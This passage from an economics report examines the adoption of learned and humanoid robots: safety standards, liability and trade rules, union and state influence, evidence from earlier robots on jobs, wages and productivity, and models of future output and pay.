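where $F$ is the largest force allowed on that part of the body, $k$ is the body part's stiffness, and $m_R$ and $m_H$ are the moving masses of the robot and the person. For a brief knock on the chest the document allows 280 newtons, with a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and a body mass of 40 kg. An arm with 10 kg of moving mass can then go at about 0.6 metres per second, and one with 40 kg at about 0.4. People often reach for things faster than that. A robot that shares space with staff may therefore have to work slowly however good its software is, and lower speed raises every part of its hourly cost. The alternative is a fence, or a scanner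 that stops the robot when somebody comes close.

The revised standard also uses "collaborative applications" in place of the older term "collaborative robots", because an otherwise safe arm is dangerous when it holds a knife. The safety assessment covers the robot together with its tool, workpiece and surroundings. That makes sense, but it is awkward for a robot sold on its ability to change jobs every week, because the owner has to assess a whole range of tasks in advance or repeat the assessment when the work changes.

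Humanoids pose an additional safety problem. The normal response to danger is to cut the power, which stops an arm bolted to the floor but topples a robot that stays upright only by constantly adjusting its balance. Engineers are writing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability. Until it is finished, each maker has to persuade customers and inspectors case by case that its robots are safe. The simplest solution is to keep people away from the robot, but that removes much of the reason for giving it a human shape.

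In the European Union, a new Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Makers can still declare conformity themselves for most machines, but an outside body must assess any machine that uses self-evolving, machine-learned software for a safety function. Developers can avoid this by having the learned model do the task and a conventional scanner and controller stop the robot. They would probably do so anyway, since nobody can yet show that a learned model is reliable enough to be the only safeguard. The regulation could still delay robots that need learned perception to recognise danger, for example when they work among care home residents.

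### Who pays when a robot hurts someone?

If a robot injures someone, the fault may lie with its maker, the model's developer, the integrator or the employer who recorded the training demonstrations. American workers' compensation usually pays an injured employee regardless of fault and bars a suit against the employer, but the employee can still sue the robot's maker.

The EU has gone further towards settling who is liable for learned systems. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, counts software as a product. It makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of negligence, including defects from updates they control. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control takes on the manufacturer's liability. That rule might apply to an integrator that fine-tunes a robot model for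 a customer, and courts will have to decide when it does.

Clear rules about who bears a risk may help adoption, because they make the risk easier for insurers to price. Insurers will still want accident data, and hardly any exists for learned robots outside driving. Robots that work in fenced areas should need much less of it than Waymo's cars did.

### Unions

Unions can slow automation by contract. The contract covering dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts until September 2030 rules out fully automated cargo equipment. In January 2026, after Hyundai announced plans to use humanoid robots in its plants, the company's South Korean union said it would not accept a single one without an agreement.

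In American plant data, however, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that robot hubs tend to have higher union membership. This is only a correlation, and some of it may reflect heavy industries that have both unions and robots. Unions may also encourage automation by raising labour costs. One largely unionised Ohio manufacturer told Berger and colleagues that without steady gains in productivity, non-union competitors would undercut it. South Korea has strong unions in its car plants and more robots per worker than any other country. Unions have probably had more influence on who benefits from robots, and on how quickly staff numbers fall, than on whether large manufacturers buy them.

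### Tariffs and bans

The United States imports most of its robots, and its trade policy is unsettled. On 28 October 2026 President Trump signed a proclamation declaring that imports of robots and industrial machinery threaten national security. *Robot imports ‘threaten to impair the national security’, Trump says* (Stan, 2026) reports that the proclamation sets no tariffs for now. Officials have 180 days, until late April 2027, to negotiate with trading partners of their choice, and the president may then impose tariffs or quotas.

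A tariff on robots alone would raise costs only slightly, because the robot is a small part of the total. If a 25% tariff added $7,500 to the $30,000 robot in the first cost example, each human-equivalent hour would cost $30.00 instead of $28.80. A tariff on machinery and parts would do more harm. Sun (2026), in *Who Builds the Machines That Build the Machines?*, finds that the US imports about half of its machine tools, and that no American company is known to make grinders for small, precise gears in volume. Factories that make robot joints need such tools, so a broad tariff would make it more expensive to build the industry that the proclamation is meant to encourage.

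Humanoids already face a stricter rule. In July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission announced a ban on new foreign-made models, which ABC News described as aimed mainly at China (*US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security*, 2026). The same month, the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop the military from using Chinese robots (Chen, *US eyes ban on Chinese humanoid robots as US-China tech rivalry intensifies*, 2026). Other lawmakers pressed for the GUARD Act, which would keep Chinese humanoids and four-legged robots out of critical infrastructure (IANS, *US lawmakers target Chinese robots over security*, 2026).

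These bans could matter more than a tariff. Replacing the $30,000 robot in the cost example with one at Figure's $130,000 price would raise the cost of a human-equivalent hour from $28.80 to $44.80. The bans have little effect on actual work today, since laboratories buy many of the cheap Chinese machines. That effect would grow if humanoids became useful before American makers cut their prices. Until then, American researchers may have fewer cheap robots to experiment with.

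### State support

China supports both the makers and the buyers of robots. Besides the five-year plan and the training centres that local governments pay for, Beijing announced a state-backed venture fund in March 2025, meant to attract about 1 trillion yuan (some $140 billion) over 20 years for robotics, AI and other technologies. Some of this money will go to companies with no customers, but the surviving companies will have bought parts in large volumes, which is likely to lower prices for everyone.

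The United States has supported adoption mostly through the tax code. A July 2025 law lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment in the first year. Compared with ordinary depreciation, this is worth about 4% of the equipment's price to a company that pays 21% tax and discounts future tax savings at 10% a year. The deduction doesn't help a small workshop find an integrator. ITIF argues for a national robotics strategy that covers adoption as well as production, and the Census evidence supports at least the emphasis on adoption.

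In January 2024, South Korea's government set a target of a million robots in use by 2030, with over 3 trillion won of public and private investment. In April 2025 it formed an alliance of robot makers, universities and parts suppliers to develop humanoids. Japan has a scheme that more directly addresses the problem Berger and Armstrong describe. Since 2024 it has paid up to half the price of labour-saving machines that small firms choose from an approved catalogue, which includes cleaning and serving robots. The catalogue saves owners the work of specifying a system, but it can only list machines that need little fitting.

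### Ageing and labour shortages

Countries with ageing workforces have adopted robots faster. In *Demographics and Automation* (2022), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo compared countries by the change in the ratio of workers over 55 to younger workers. Where this ratio rose by 10 percentage points more, firms added about 0.9 more robots per thousand workers between the early 1990s and 2015, compared with an average increase of about three. Ageing alone accounted for roughly a third of the differences in robot adoption between countries. Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that ageing makes machines more attractive because it creates a shortage of middle-aged workers, who do most manual production work.

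Ageing and automation might be linked only because both happen in rich countries. To address this, Acemoglu and Restrepo predicted ageing from birth rates decades earlier, which later robot purchases can't have influenced, and the link held. It was strongest in industries that relied most on middle-aged workers.

An ageing population isn't enough by itself to increase robot adoption. Japan has one of the oldest populations in the world, yet its robot installations fell in 2025. Factories buy robots when they have orders to fill, and an ageing country may have fewer customers. Ageing is also slow and predictable, so it can explain why Korea has more robots than Britain but not why adoption would suddenly speed up.

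At the end of 1964 the United States ended the bracero programme, which had brought in nearly half a million seasonal farm workers from Mexico. Michael Clemens, Ethan Lewis and Hannah Postel (2018) found that wages for American farm workers rose no faster in the states that lost the most braceros. Tomato growers responded by switching to a mechanical harvester that engineers had already developed, and within a few years machines picked nearly all of California's processing tomatoes. Growers of crops that had no such machine, including asparagus and strawberries, cut production.

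A shortage of warehouse staff or welders could speed up purchases of robots that already do part of that work. Nursing homes are also short of staff, but no robot on sale can wash or dress a resident, so for now the homes are more likely to close beds.

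## What have earlier robots done to jobs, wages and productivity?

Factories in rich countries have installed robots in large numbers since the early 1990s, long enough for economists to measure what happened to workers. American regions with many robots lost jobs, German regions did not, and firms that bought robots usually hired more people. The studies disagree largely because they compare different groups.

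### Three effects on the demand for labour

*Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) models production as a set of tasks that either people or robots can do. When robots become able to do another task, they take that work from people (the displacement effect). They also make the product cheaper, so customers buy more of it and have more to spend on other things, and firms need more people for the remaining tasks (the productivity effect). People may also find work in new tasks, such as maintaining robots. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) calls this the reinstatement effect and argues that it always raises demand for labour.

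Suppose a plant employs 100 people, and robots take over the welding that 30 of them did. If lower prices raise sales by 15%, the plant needs about 80 people (70 × 1.15). Sales would have to rise by 43% to bring employment back to 100.

The productivity effect depends on how much money the robots save. In the simplest version of the 2020 model, a closed economy with a fixed amount of other equipment, employment rises only if

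$$\pi > \frac{1-\alpha+\eta}{1+\eta}$$

(this leaves out a small effect of higher incomes on people's willingness to work). $\pi$ is the fraction by which a robot cuts the cost of a task, and $\alpha$ is the share of production costs that goes to tasks done by people or robots, about two-thirds. $\eta$ measures how steeply the price of robots and their installation rises as firms buy more. If the price doesn't rise ($\eta = 0$), robots have to cut the cost of a task by more than about 33%. At Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate of 0.79 for $\eta$, they have to cut it by more than 63%, but the assumed saving is only 30%.

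A robot that is barely cheaper than a worker is the worst kind for employment, because it takes over as much work as a very cheap one but adds little to output. The threshold would be lower in the long run, when firms could also invest in other equipment.

The 2019 paper estimates how the balance between displacement and new tasks has shifted in the United States. From 1947 to 1987, displacement reduced labour demand by about 0.5% a year and new tasks added about as much. From 1987 to 2017, displacement reduced it by about 0.7% a year and new tasks added only about 0.35%. Acemoglu and Restrepo infer both effects from changes in the share of each industry's income that goes to workers, after allowing for wages and the cost of capital. Moving work abroad can also lower that share, so these figures are weak evidence about robots in particular.

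### Job losses in American regions

Nobody had records of where American robots were, so Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred it from the industries in each of 722 commuting zones, areas within which most people both live and work:

$$\text{exposure}_c = \sum_i \ell_{ci} \times R_i$$

$\ell_{ci}$ is the share of zone $c$'s workers in industry $i$, and $R_i$ is the number of robots the industry added per thousand workers, beyond what its growth in output would explain. If a tenth of a zone's workers are in an industry that added 20 robots per thousand workers, that industry adds 2 to the zone's exposure.

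A simple comparison of zones could mislead, because the same event may cause both robot purchases and job losses. If a union pushed up wages at American car plants, for example, the owners might both buy robots and close plants. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore predicted each zone's exposure to robots from its mix of industries in 1970 and the robots that the same industries added in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden. American labour disputes can hardly have caused Danish firms to buy robots, so the prediction should mostly reflect improvements in the technology. The method fails if something else hurt the same industries in both America and Europe.

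Between 1990 and 2007, one more robot per thousand workers lowered a zone's employment by 0.39% of its population, or about six jobs per robot, and its hourly wages by 0.77%. Roughly two of the six jobs were in manufacturing, and most of the others were in construction, shops and personal services, whose local customers had less to spend. About three-quarters of the extra people without jobs stopped looking for work. Wages fell mainly in the lower third of the distribution, and no education group gained, including people with master's degrees or doctorates.

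The national loss is smaller because consumers and shareholders across the country benefit from the cheaper goods and the profits. With those gains included, the model gives a loss of 3.3 jobs per robot, or about 400,000 jobs from the roughly 120,000 robots the country added from 1993 to 2007. Wages fell by 0.42%. Growth in Chinese imports over the period reduced local employment about two and a half times as much as robots did.

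### How firm is the American estimate?

The car industry's share of local employment explains 67% of the differences in exposure to robots between zones, so the study might be measuring the troubles of Detroit's carmakers. To check, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated the effects of car-industry robots and all other robots separately. One car-industry robot per thousand workers lowered employment by 0.46 percentage points, and one robot in other industries lowered it by 0.37, a difference that could easily be chance. Leaving out the ten most exposed zones, including Detroit, made the estimated employment loss larger. The employment result therefore doesn't depend on cars alone. The wage result is less certain, because some of the estimates for other industries are too imprecise to rule out no effect.

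From 1970 to 1990, employment and wages in the exposed zones followed much the same path as elsewhere, which suggests the zones were not already declining. Allowing for Chinese imports, computers and other equipment barely changed the results. But the study treats textiles, paper and printing separately because they were shrinking for other reasons, and without that adjustment the estimated employment loss is about 30% smaller.

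A more technical objection is that the 722 zones' exposure to robots comes from only 19 industries. The same shocks affect zones with similar industries, which can make ordinary margins of error too narrow. Acemoglu and Restrepo recalculated the margins with a method designed for this problem and found no systematic difference. That answers the statistical objection, but no calculation can rule out an unmeasured shock to the one or two industries that bought most of the robots.

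The national figure is the least certain because it relies on assumptions about trade between regions, the 30% cost saving and how much work a robot does. Extending the data from 2007 to 2014 makes the estimated local employment loss about 40% smaller and the wage loss about 40% larger. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest that lower pay may have brought some of the jobs back.

### Why Germany lost no jobs overall

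Wolfgang Dauth, Sebastian Findeisen, Jens Suedekum and Nicole Woessner applied a similar method to German regions in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021). An earlier version of their study estimated that each robot eliminated two manufacturing jobs, about 275,000 in total between 1994 and 2014. That is close to the American loss in manufacturing alone, but in Germany new service jobs in the same regions made up for the whole loss.

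The way German plants adjusted is probably part of the explanation. Workers in industries with more robots became more likely to stay with their employer, often in a different task. The plants cut jobs by hiring fewer young people. Vu and Yin (2026), in *Automation and Disability*, credit Germany's vocational training and the practice of moving staff within firms. If fewer people lost their pay, local shops would also have kept more customers, which would help explain why services grew instead of shrinking.

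The adjustment to robots still hurt some German workers. Machine operators with mid-level qualifications earned less than they otherwise would have, while managers gained. Productivity rose without a matching rise in average wages, and young people who might have found factory jobs had to look elsewhere.

### What robots added to productivity

The evidence on productivity is more favourable. *Robots at Work* (Graetz and Michaels, 2018) compared industries across 17 countries from 1993 to 2007. To isolate the effect of robots, it used the fact that some industries started with more of the tasks robots do well, such as welding and painting. Robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, or about 5% over the 14 years. They also raised total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labour and capital) and lowered prices.

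That is a large effect from a small investment. Robots made up just over 2% of all capital, according to IZA's *Robots at work boosting productivity without killing jobs*, which summarizes an earlier version of the study. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated that steam power added to British productivity growth at a similar rate, about 0.35 points a year, but for four times as long, from 1850 to 1910.

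Graetz and Michaels found no significant fall in total employment, although the share of hours worked by low-skilled people fell. This conflicts with the American result less directly than it seems to, because a comparison between industries can show whether car making lost jobs relative to food processing but would largely miss the effect on a hairdresser near the car plant who lost customers.

Researchers disagree about whether robots reduce labour's share of income. IZA reports no significant effect, while Acemoglu and Restrepo found that the share fell by 0.8 percentage points in American industries for each extra robot per thousand workers. Most studies of individual firms also find a decline.

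### Adopting firms grow at their rivals' expense

Firms that buy robots usually expand. *Robots and Firms* (Koch, Manuylov and Smolka, 2021) followed Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016, and *Robots and Workers* (Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen, 2025) studied Dutch firms from 2009 to 2020. The table shows how firms that adopted robots changed relative to similar firms that didn't.

| | Spain | Netherlands |
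|---|---|---|
| Output | +20–25% within four years | +15% |
| Employment | +10% | +4% (hours worked) |
| Labour's share | −5 to −7 percentage points | −5 percentage points |

Some of this growth is business taken from competitors. In the Netherlands, a typical increase in rivals' use of robots (one standard deviation) cut a firm's output by 4.4% and its hours worked by 6%. The Spanish firms that didn't adopt robots also lost jobs.

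*Competing with Robots* (2020), by Acemoglu, Claire Lelarge and Restrepo, studied 55,390 French manufacturers. Only 598 of them bought robots between 2010 and 2015, but those firms employed about a fifth of the workforce. They hired more people, yet an industry in which firms with 20% of its sales adopted robots lost about 3.2% of its jobs overall. An employer may therefore be right that robots created jobs at its own company even if the industry lost jobs. Because adopters employ a minority of workers, smaller percentage losses at other firms can outweigh their gains. For example, if firms with 20% of the workers grow by 10% and the rest shrink by 5%, the industry loses 2% of its jobs.

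Better-performing firms also adopt robots first, so some of their growth would have happened anyway. Koch and colleagues found that Spanish adopters were performing better before they bought robots. In the Dutch data, only 218 of nearly 47,000 firms were adopters, and they probably had about 65 robots each on average.

### Which workers gain and which lose

The Dutch study follows the same people from year to year, which most other studies can't do. Acemoglu and colleagues divided workers into those whose tasks a robot could take over and everyone else. They defined the first group in three ways: by routine manual work, by occupations that match the jobs robots do, and by low education. About 11% of industrial workers did routine manual work.

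After a firm adopted robots, hourly wages were about 5% lower for its routine manual workers and 3.5% higher for its other staff. But adopters already employed people with higher earning power in jobs robots couldn't do, which explains about half of the effect. Comparing each worker only with his or her own earlier pay gives a gain of about 1.5% for other staff. The loss for routine workers was about 1%, too small to distinguish from zero. The gap between the two groups in the same firm, about 2.3%, is better established.

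Few existing workers lost their jobs, perhaps because Dutch law makes dismissal difficult, but their hours fell by about 2%. Total hours at adopting firms rose because the firms hired new people, whom these worker-level estimates leave out. Which workers a study includes also matters in Germany, where a study of people already in the plants would show more stable jobs but miss the young people whom the plants never hired.

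Vu and Yin applied the American method to people with disabilities and found that robots reduced their employment by 3.4 percentage points, compared with 3.7 for everyone else. People with impaired sight or hearing lost 5.5 points, and people with cognitive difficulties had no significant loss. Losses this large are hard to believe, because Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate for almost the same years implies a loss of about 0.4 points in the average commuting zone. The ranking of the groups is more credible, because any error that affects all of them would partly cancel out when the groups are compared.

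### Robots in Japanese nursing homes

Hardly any research covers service robots. Karen Eggleston, Yong Suk Lee and Toshiaki Iizuka studied Japanese nursing homes in *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (2021). Some prefectures subsidise care robots more generously than others, so the researchers could compare homes with stronger and weaker incentives to buy them.

Nursing homes with robots employed more care workers and nurses, mainly on flexible contracts, and had less trouble keeping staff. Regular nurses earned less per month, which the researchers think reflects a lighter workload. The robots helped carers with lifting and monitoring, and the homes were already short of staff. This is good evidence that robots can raise employment when they make an unpopular job easier, but it would not apply to a robot that could do the whole job.

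### Would robots with learned control have the same effects?

None of these studies covers robots run by learned models. The Dutch data end in 2020, and Vu and Yin's May 2026 paper uses data only through 2019. The evidence also comes from a narrow set of workplaces. In the American study, four industries (cars, electronics, plastics and chemicals, and metal products) used 70% of all robots, and the robots mostly did fixed tasks.

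The estimate of jobs lost per industrial robot won't apply to robots with learned perception and control. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that an industrial robot does the work of three people in the tasks it takes over. The example robot in the earlier cost comparison works at half human speed for 5,000 hours a year, which equals about one and a quarter full-time workers. A million such robots would displace far fewer people than a million welding arms. The amount of work robots take over and the money they save are a better basis for comparison.

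In the model, the first learned robots worth buying will be only slightly cheaper than the workers they replace, so they will displace people without adding much to output. If prices keep falling, the productivity effect will grow. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the high value of $\eta$ to a limited supply of local integrators, and learned control could make firms less dependent on them by making set-up easier. Removing that bottleneck entirely would lower the required saving in the formula from 63% to 33%.

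The bigger difference is that general robots could eventually do some of the service work that displaced workers might turn to. German regions recovered because services hired more people. Transport and warehousing, food service, and cleaning and grounds work employ about 31 million Americans, compared with about 9 million in production jobs. If robots spread through all of these at once, a laid-off machine operator would have fewer jobs to move to. That could take a long time, though, because kitchen work and cleaning are still difficult for robots, and care and teaching jobs would remain open for longer.

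The effect of a new technology on employment also seems to depend on how many of a job's tasks it affects. In *Technology and Labor Markets* (2025), Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues matched the text of American patents to descriptions of occupations since 1850. Employment in an occupation usually fell after new technology reached its manual tasks. It fell less when the technology affected only some of the tasks, because workers could spend more time on the others. Automatic telephone exchanges, by contrast, took over nearly everything an operator did. A welding arm affects one task, but a general robot might learn several tasks in the same job, which would leave the worker with fewer others to do.

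Liu and colleagues also predict that AI will shift demand towards jobs with lower pay and less education, reversing the pattern of the twentieth century. They assume AI mainly replaces mental work. If robots improve at the same time as office software, some of the manual jobs their forecast favours would also be under pressure.

The speed of change could matter as much as its direction. German plants shrank their workforces over two decades largely by hiring fewer people. If about 2.5% of a plant's workers retire each year and none are replaced, its staff falls by about 22% in ten years without layoffs. If robots replaced half of the plant's labor in that time, they would force layoffs, even in countries whose institutions have so far protected existing workers.

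## How much could robots add to output, and what would happen to pay?

The amount of work robots take over and the money they save also determine how much they add to output. Economists combine the two in a standard formula for the gain in total factor productivity (TFP):

$$\text{TFP gain} \approx \text{share of output spent on the automated tasks} \times \text{average cost saving}$$

Suppose physical work accounts for 20% of output. The table works out two illustrative cases for the next ten years.

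| Case | Physical work robots take over | Cost saving | TFP gain over the decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 15% | 30% | 0.20 × 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.9% |
| Large | 50% | 60% | 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.60 = 6% |

The savings are close to those of the example robot in the cost comparison. That robot breaks even against a worker who costs $28.80 an hour. It saves about 28% if integration falls to $10,000, and about 59% if one person can also supervise 20 robots. The large case adds about 0.6 percentage points a year, compared with the 0.36 points that earlier robots added to labour productivity growth in 17 countries.

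The 20% is on the high side for the United States, where pay for physical tasks is about $3.2 trillion, or $4.6 trillion (17% of output) with employers' other costs. William Blair's *Debt Geopolitics and Humanoid Robotics Unlocking Productivity in a Changing World* gives only $1.3–1.7 trillion in wages for physical roles, even though an investment bank has reason to make the market look large. Its estimate probably covers fewer jobs. Halving the 20% would halve both gains.

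### Does the formula freeze technology?

The economist Charles Hulten showed in 1978 that, in a competitive economy, the effect of a small improvement depends only on how much people spend on the thing that improved. If welding accounts for 1% of all spending and becomes 20% cheaper, the economy can make everything it made before with 0.2% fewer resources.

Daron Acemoglu applied this result to AI in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He started with the fifth of American tasks that AI might affect and kept the 23% of them that the vision study by Svanberg and colleagues suggested would be worth automating. Multiplying the resulting 4.6% of tasks by a cost saving of about 14% gave a TFP gain of at most 0.66% over ten years.

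Binder objects that this effectively assumes AI will keep its 2023 abilities for a decade. He is right about the inputs, since the 23% came from vision systems at the prices of the time. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, report that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's inputs and got about 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times his estimate.

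The formula works with any share and any saving, so a forecaster can use the abilities that robots may have in 2036. The result for robots depends heavily on which abilities the forecaster uses. Legate-Yang and Massenkoff found robots cheaper than people for work that pays about $20 billion a year, which is about 0.1% of American output when employers' other costs are included. A 30% saving on that work would add 0.03% to output. The modest case assumes that robots take over about 30 times as much work.

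Acemoglu's approach also has merit, because a ten-year gain comes mostly from technology that firms have had time to install, and robots take longer to install than software. A robot ability that arrives in 2034 will have little effect on output by 2036.

Another criticism, in *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, is that the estimate leaves out AI's effect on research, which could speed up productivity growth in every industry. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI's boost to research raises labour productivity by well under 1% by 2030 even in its extreme scenario, because research still depends on physical tasks. Robots that did laboratory work would loosen that limit, though probably too late to add much by 2036.

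### Adding equipment

The TFP gain does not include the output that comes from having more equipment. Suppose $100 of output takes $60 of labour and $40 of equipment, close to the present American split, and firms can replace labour only by using robots. In the large case, robots do $10 of the labour for $4. The same output now takes $50 of labour and $44 of equipment, so firms make an extra $6. They compete for workers until pay has risen by 12%, which brings the labour bill to $56 and the total cost back to $100. If everyone who lost a task finds other work, the original workforce can also make $120 of output, up from $100.

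| Long-run effect | Modest case | Large case |
|---|---|---|
| TFP | +0.9% | +6% |
| Output | +5% | +20% |
| Average pay | +1.6% | +12% |
| Labour's share of income (now 60%) | 58% | 56% |

A common shortcut, dividing the TFP gain by labour's share, gives smaller output gains of 1.5% and 10%. It assumes that equipment grows only in proportion to output, so it leaves out the extra equipment that robots add.

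Neither set of figures is a forecast for 2036. The calculation assumes that investors supply equipment at today's cost of capital and that displaced workers are as productive in their new jobs as in their old ones. In the large case, the country would need 20% more buildings and ordinary machinery, which in the United States would cost more than half a year's output. If robots last only three years, about a fifth of the extra output would go to replacing them.

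### How many robots would that take?

A full-time worker does about 2,000 hours a year. If $N$ robots run $H$ hours a year at speed $s$ relative to a person, they do the work of

$$W = N \times \frac{s \times H}{2{,}000}$$

full-time workers. The percentages below are shares of the roughly 3.6 billion people in work worldwide.

| Speed and running time | Workers per robot | 10 million robots | 100 million robots |
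|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter of human speed, 2,000 hours | 0.25 | 2.5 million (0.07%) | 25 million (0.7%) |
| Half speed, 5,000 hours | 1.25 | 12.5 million (0.35%) | 125 million (3.5%) |
| Human speed, 5,000 hours | 2.5 | 25 million (0.7%) | 250 million (7%) |

These figures ignore supervisors. With one supervisor for every five running robots, a half-speed robot frees about 0.75 of a worker, not 1.25.

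Robots will affect output more than the share of workers suggests, because firms will put them where pay is high. Rich countries have around 650 million workers but produce about 60% of world output. If physical tasks take up 46% of working time there, as in the United States, that work equals 300 million full-time jobs. A hundred million half-speed robots could do about 42% of it, or 25% of the world's physical work measured by value. This would raise world TFP by 1.5% if the robots did the work at a 30% saving, and by 3% at a 60% saving. Ten million robots would raise it by 0.15–0.3%.

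For the world to reach the modest case, rich countries would need about 60 million half-speed robots. If each lasted three years, makers would have to build 20 million a year just to replace them, well above the 5–10 million humanoids a year that Denain and Rivière consider plausible after a huge jump in demand. The target would be much easier to reach if robots worked at human speed and lasted five years, because 30 million would then be enough and replacing them would take 6 million a year. The large case would need 200 million half-speed robots, which makes it very unlikely worldwide by 2036.

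Welding arms and driverless trucks can do more work per machine than the example robot, so the real number could be lower. But China buys most of the world's robots, and wages there are lower than in rich countries, which reduces the value of the work each robot replaces.

Physical tasks in the United States take the equivalent of about 70 million full-time workers, so the modest case needs roughly 8 million half-speed robots and the large case 28 million. Factories worldwide have only 5 million industrial robots today.

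Fiotakis, Keller and Todorova (2026), in Barclays' *Robots roll out, economies rewire*, estimate that up to 24 million humanoids could be at work in China by 2035, adding capacity equal to about 4% of the labour force. China's labour force is about 770 million, so each robot would add as much capacity as 1.3 workers, almost the same as a robot that works at half human speed for 5,000 hours a year.

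Barclays' *Equity Gilt Study 2026* (2026) also projects that robots could fill up to 60% of the gap that ageing will leave in China's workforce. The gap is 37 million workers, so robots would fill the places of about 22 million, or 0.9 per robot. The two conversions are close enough, but the robot count is ambitious. A demand shock at the end of 2029 would leave only about 22 million humanoids in use worldwide at the end of 2036, so the Barclays projection is better read as a ceiling.

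If the robots only filled vacancies, China's output would be higher than without them, even as the number of people in work fell. According to The Next Web's *Barclays says humanoid robots can offset 60% of China's 37M worker shortfall*, Barclays' projection assumes that the rest of the economy can absorb the other 40% of the decline. The projection also leaves open how many robots would displace people who still want their jobs.

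### The steps robots can't do

Suppose a builder employs 60 people to lay bricks, plaster and carry materials, and 40 to do the wiring and plumbing. If robots took over everything the 60 did, at no cost, the houses would get cheaper, but the 40 electricians and plumbers could still finish only as many as before. If the other 60 became equally good electricians and plumbers, the firm could build two and a half times as many houses.

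Economists call the wiring and plumbing a weak link, a task that limits output however much the firm has of everything else. Jones and Tonetti calculate the effect of machines doing one set of tasks without any limit, while the output of every other task stays the same:

$$\frac{\text{new output}}{\text{old output}} = \left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

Here $s$ is the share of output that now goes to those tasks. The elasticity $\sigma$ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another, with zero meaning not at all. With their preferred $\sigma$ of 0.3, unlimited automation of tasks worth a third of the economy raises output by only 18%. For physical work at 20% of output, the formula gives a 10% gain.

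That calculation assumes displaced workers don't move into the remaining tasks. If they did, and raised output there by a quarter, the total gain would be about 38%. Binder similarly argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because workers from the other 19 could move to that task.

Binder's arithmetic is right if workers can change jobs freely, and the weak-link calculation is right if they can't change jobs at all. Over ten years, most economies will be closer to the second case. A forklift driver can't become an electrician in a few months, and customers may not want 20 times as many houses. Over several decades, his argument gets stronger, since young people can train for the tasks that remain.

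Jones and Tonetti also examined how weak links have affected American growth. They estimate that if the set of automated tasks had stayed the same since 1950, later TFP growth in the private business sector would have been 87% lower, even with machines improving at their historical pace. In their account, switching from a worker to a machine brings no immediate gain when the machine is only just cheap enough to replace the worker. Automation helps mostly because it moves tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve at least 3 percentage points a year faster.

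The 87% depends on shaky data, because the figures for how many tasks each industry had automated over the years came from ChatGPT's research tool. If the true rate of automation were half what the tool reported, the estimated gap between machines and people would shrink from at least 3.6 points a year to at least 0.1. The general argument doesn't depend on that number.

One simulation puts average incomes in 2060 only 13% above the existing trend if AI continues the historical pattern. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that growth speeds up only after machines take over the vast majority of weak links, the tasks that limit total output. Robots could remove many of them, since much of the work that software leaves to people is physical. But if a robot can do only four-fifths of a plumber's tasks, the tasks left to the plumber are still a weak link.

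### Whose pay rises and whose falls?

When robots make part of a product cheaper, the productivity effect raises demand for the people who do the rest, but firms also use more of the cheap robot work and less of everything else where they can. If robots lower the price of a product by a fraction $d$, demand for the remaining workers changes by roughly

$$(\varepsilon - \sigma)\, d$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the percentage rise in sales for each 1% fall in price. At a commercial laundry where folding makes up 40% of costs, robots that fold 25% more cheaply lower the price by 10%. With $\sigma$ at 0.3 and $\varepsilon$ at 1.5, the laundry needs about 12% more drivers and machine operators. If hotels send the same sheets whatever the price, so that $\varepsilon$ is zero, it needs 3% fewer.

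Higher demand does not guarantee higher pay, because people who used to do the folding can apply for the other jobs. Pay rises most where few outsiders can do the remaining work. Korinek and colleagues cite research by David Autor and Neil Thompson showing that automating the less skilled parts of an occupation raises pay for the remaining work, while automating the expert parts lowers it. A robot that carries plasterboard would therefore help skilled plasterers, but one that does the plastering and leaves people to carry the boards would replace a skilled trade with lower-paid labouring work.

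Workers whom robots can replace completely are in the weakest position. In the model in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), the price of AI limits the pay of people who compete with it, so their pay falls as AI improves. Pay grows as fast as output for workers who make ordinary goods, and faster for those who also help to build AI. By the same reasoning, the cost of robot work would cap a warehouse picker's wage. If a human-equivalent hour of robot work costs $20.80 and an employer pays another 45% on top of wages, a picker costs the same as the robot at a wage of about $14 an hour. If the robot hour costs $11.80, that wage falls to about $8.

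That ceiling on pay applies only when employers can get as many robots as they want. Ten million robots would be too few to limit the pay of hundreds of millions of people, and robot makers can charge more while robots are scarce. Minimum wages would prevent some of the fall in pay, but there would be fewer jobs.

Pay also depends on how fast robots arrive. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, simulates a burst of automation that takes over many tasks within a few years. Pay collapses at first, because there is too little equipment to keep all the displaced workers productive. Around the ninth year, the economy has built enough equipment for pay to rise again. The example with $100 of output shows only the final stage of that process, when equipment is plentiful and everybody is back at work.

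### Labour's share of income

Pay per hour equals output per hour multiplied by labour's share of income, so pay can rise even if that share falls. If labour's share falls from 60% to 57%, pay still rises as long as output per hour grows by more than about 5.3%.

Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, argue that pay usually rises when labour's share of income falls. They estimate that labour's share is above the level that would maximise pay in the United States and 11 other rich countries, and that its decline accounts for 16% of American real wage growth from 1954 to 2019. They add that their conclusion wouldn't hold if the share fell because companies had gained market power.

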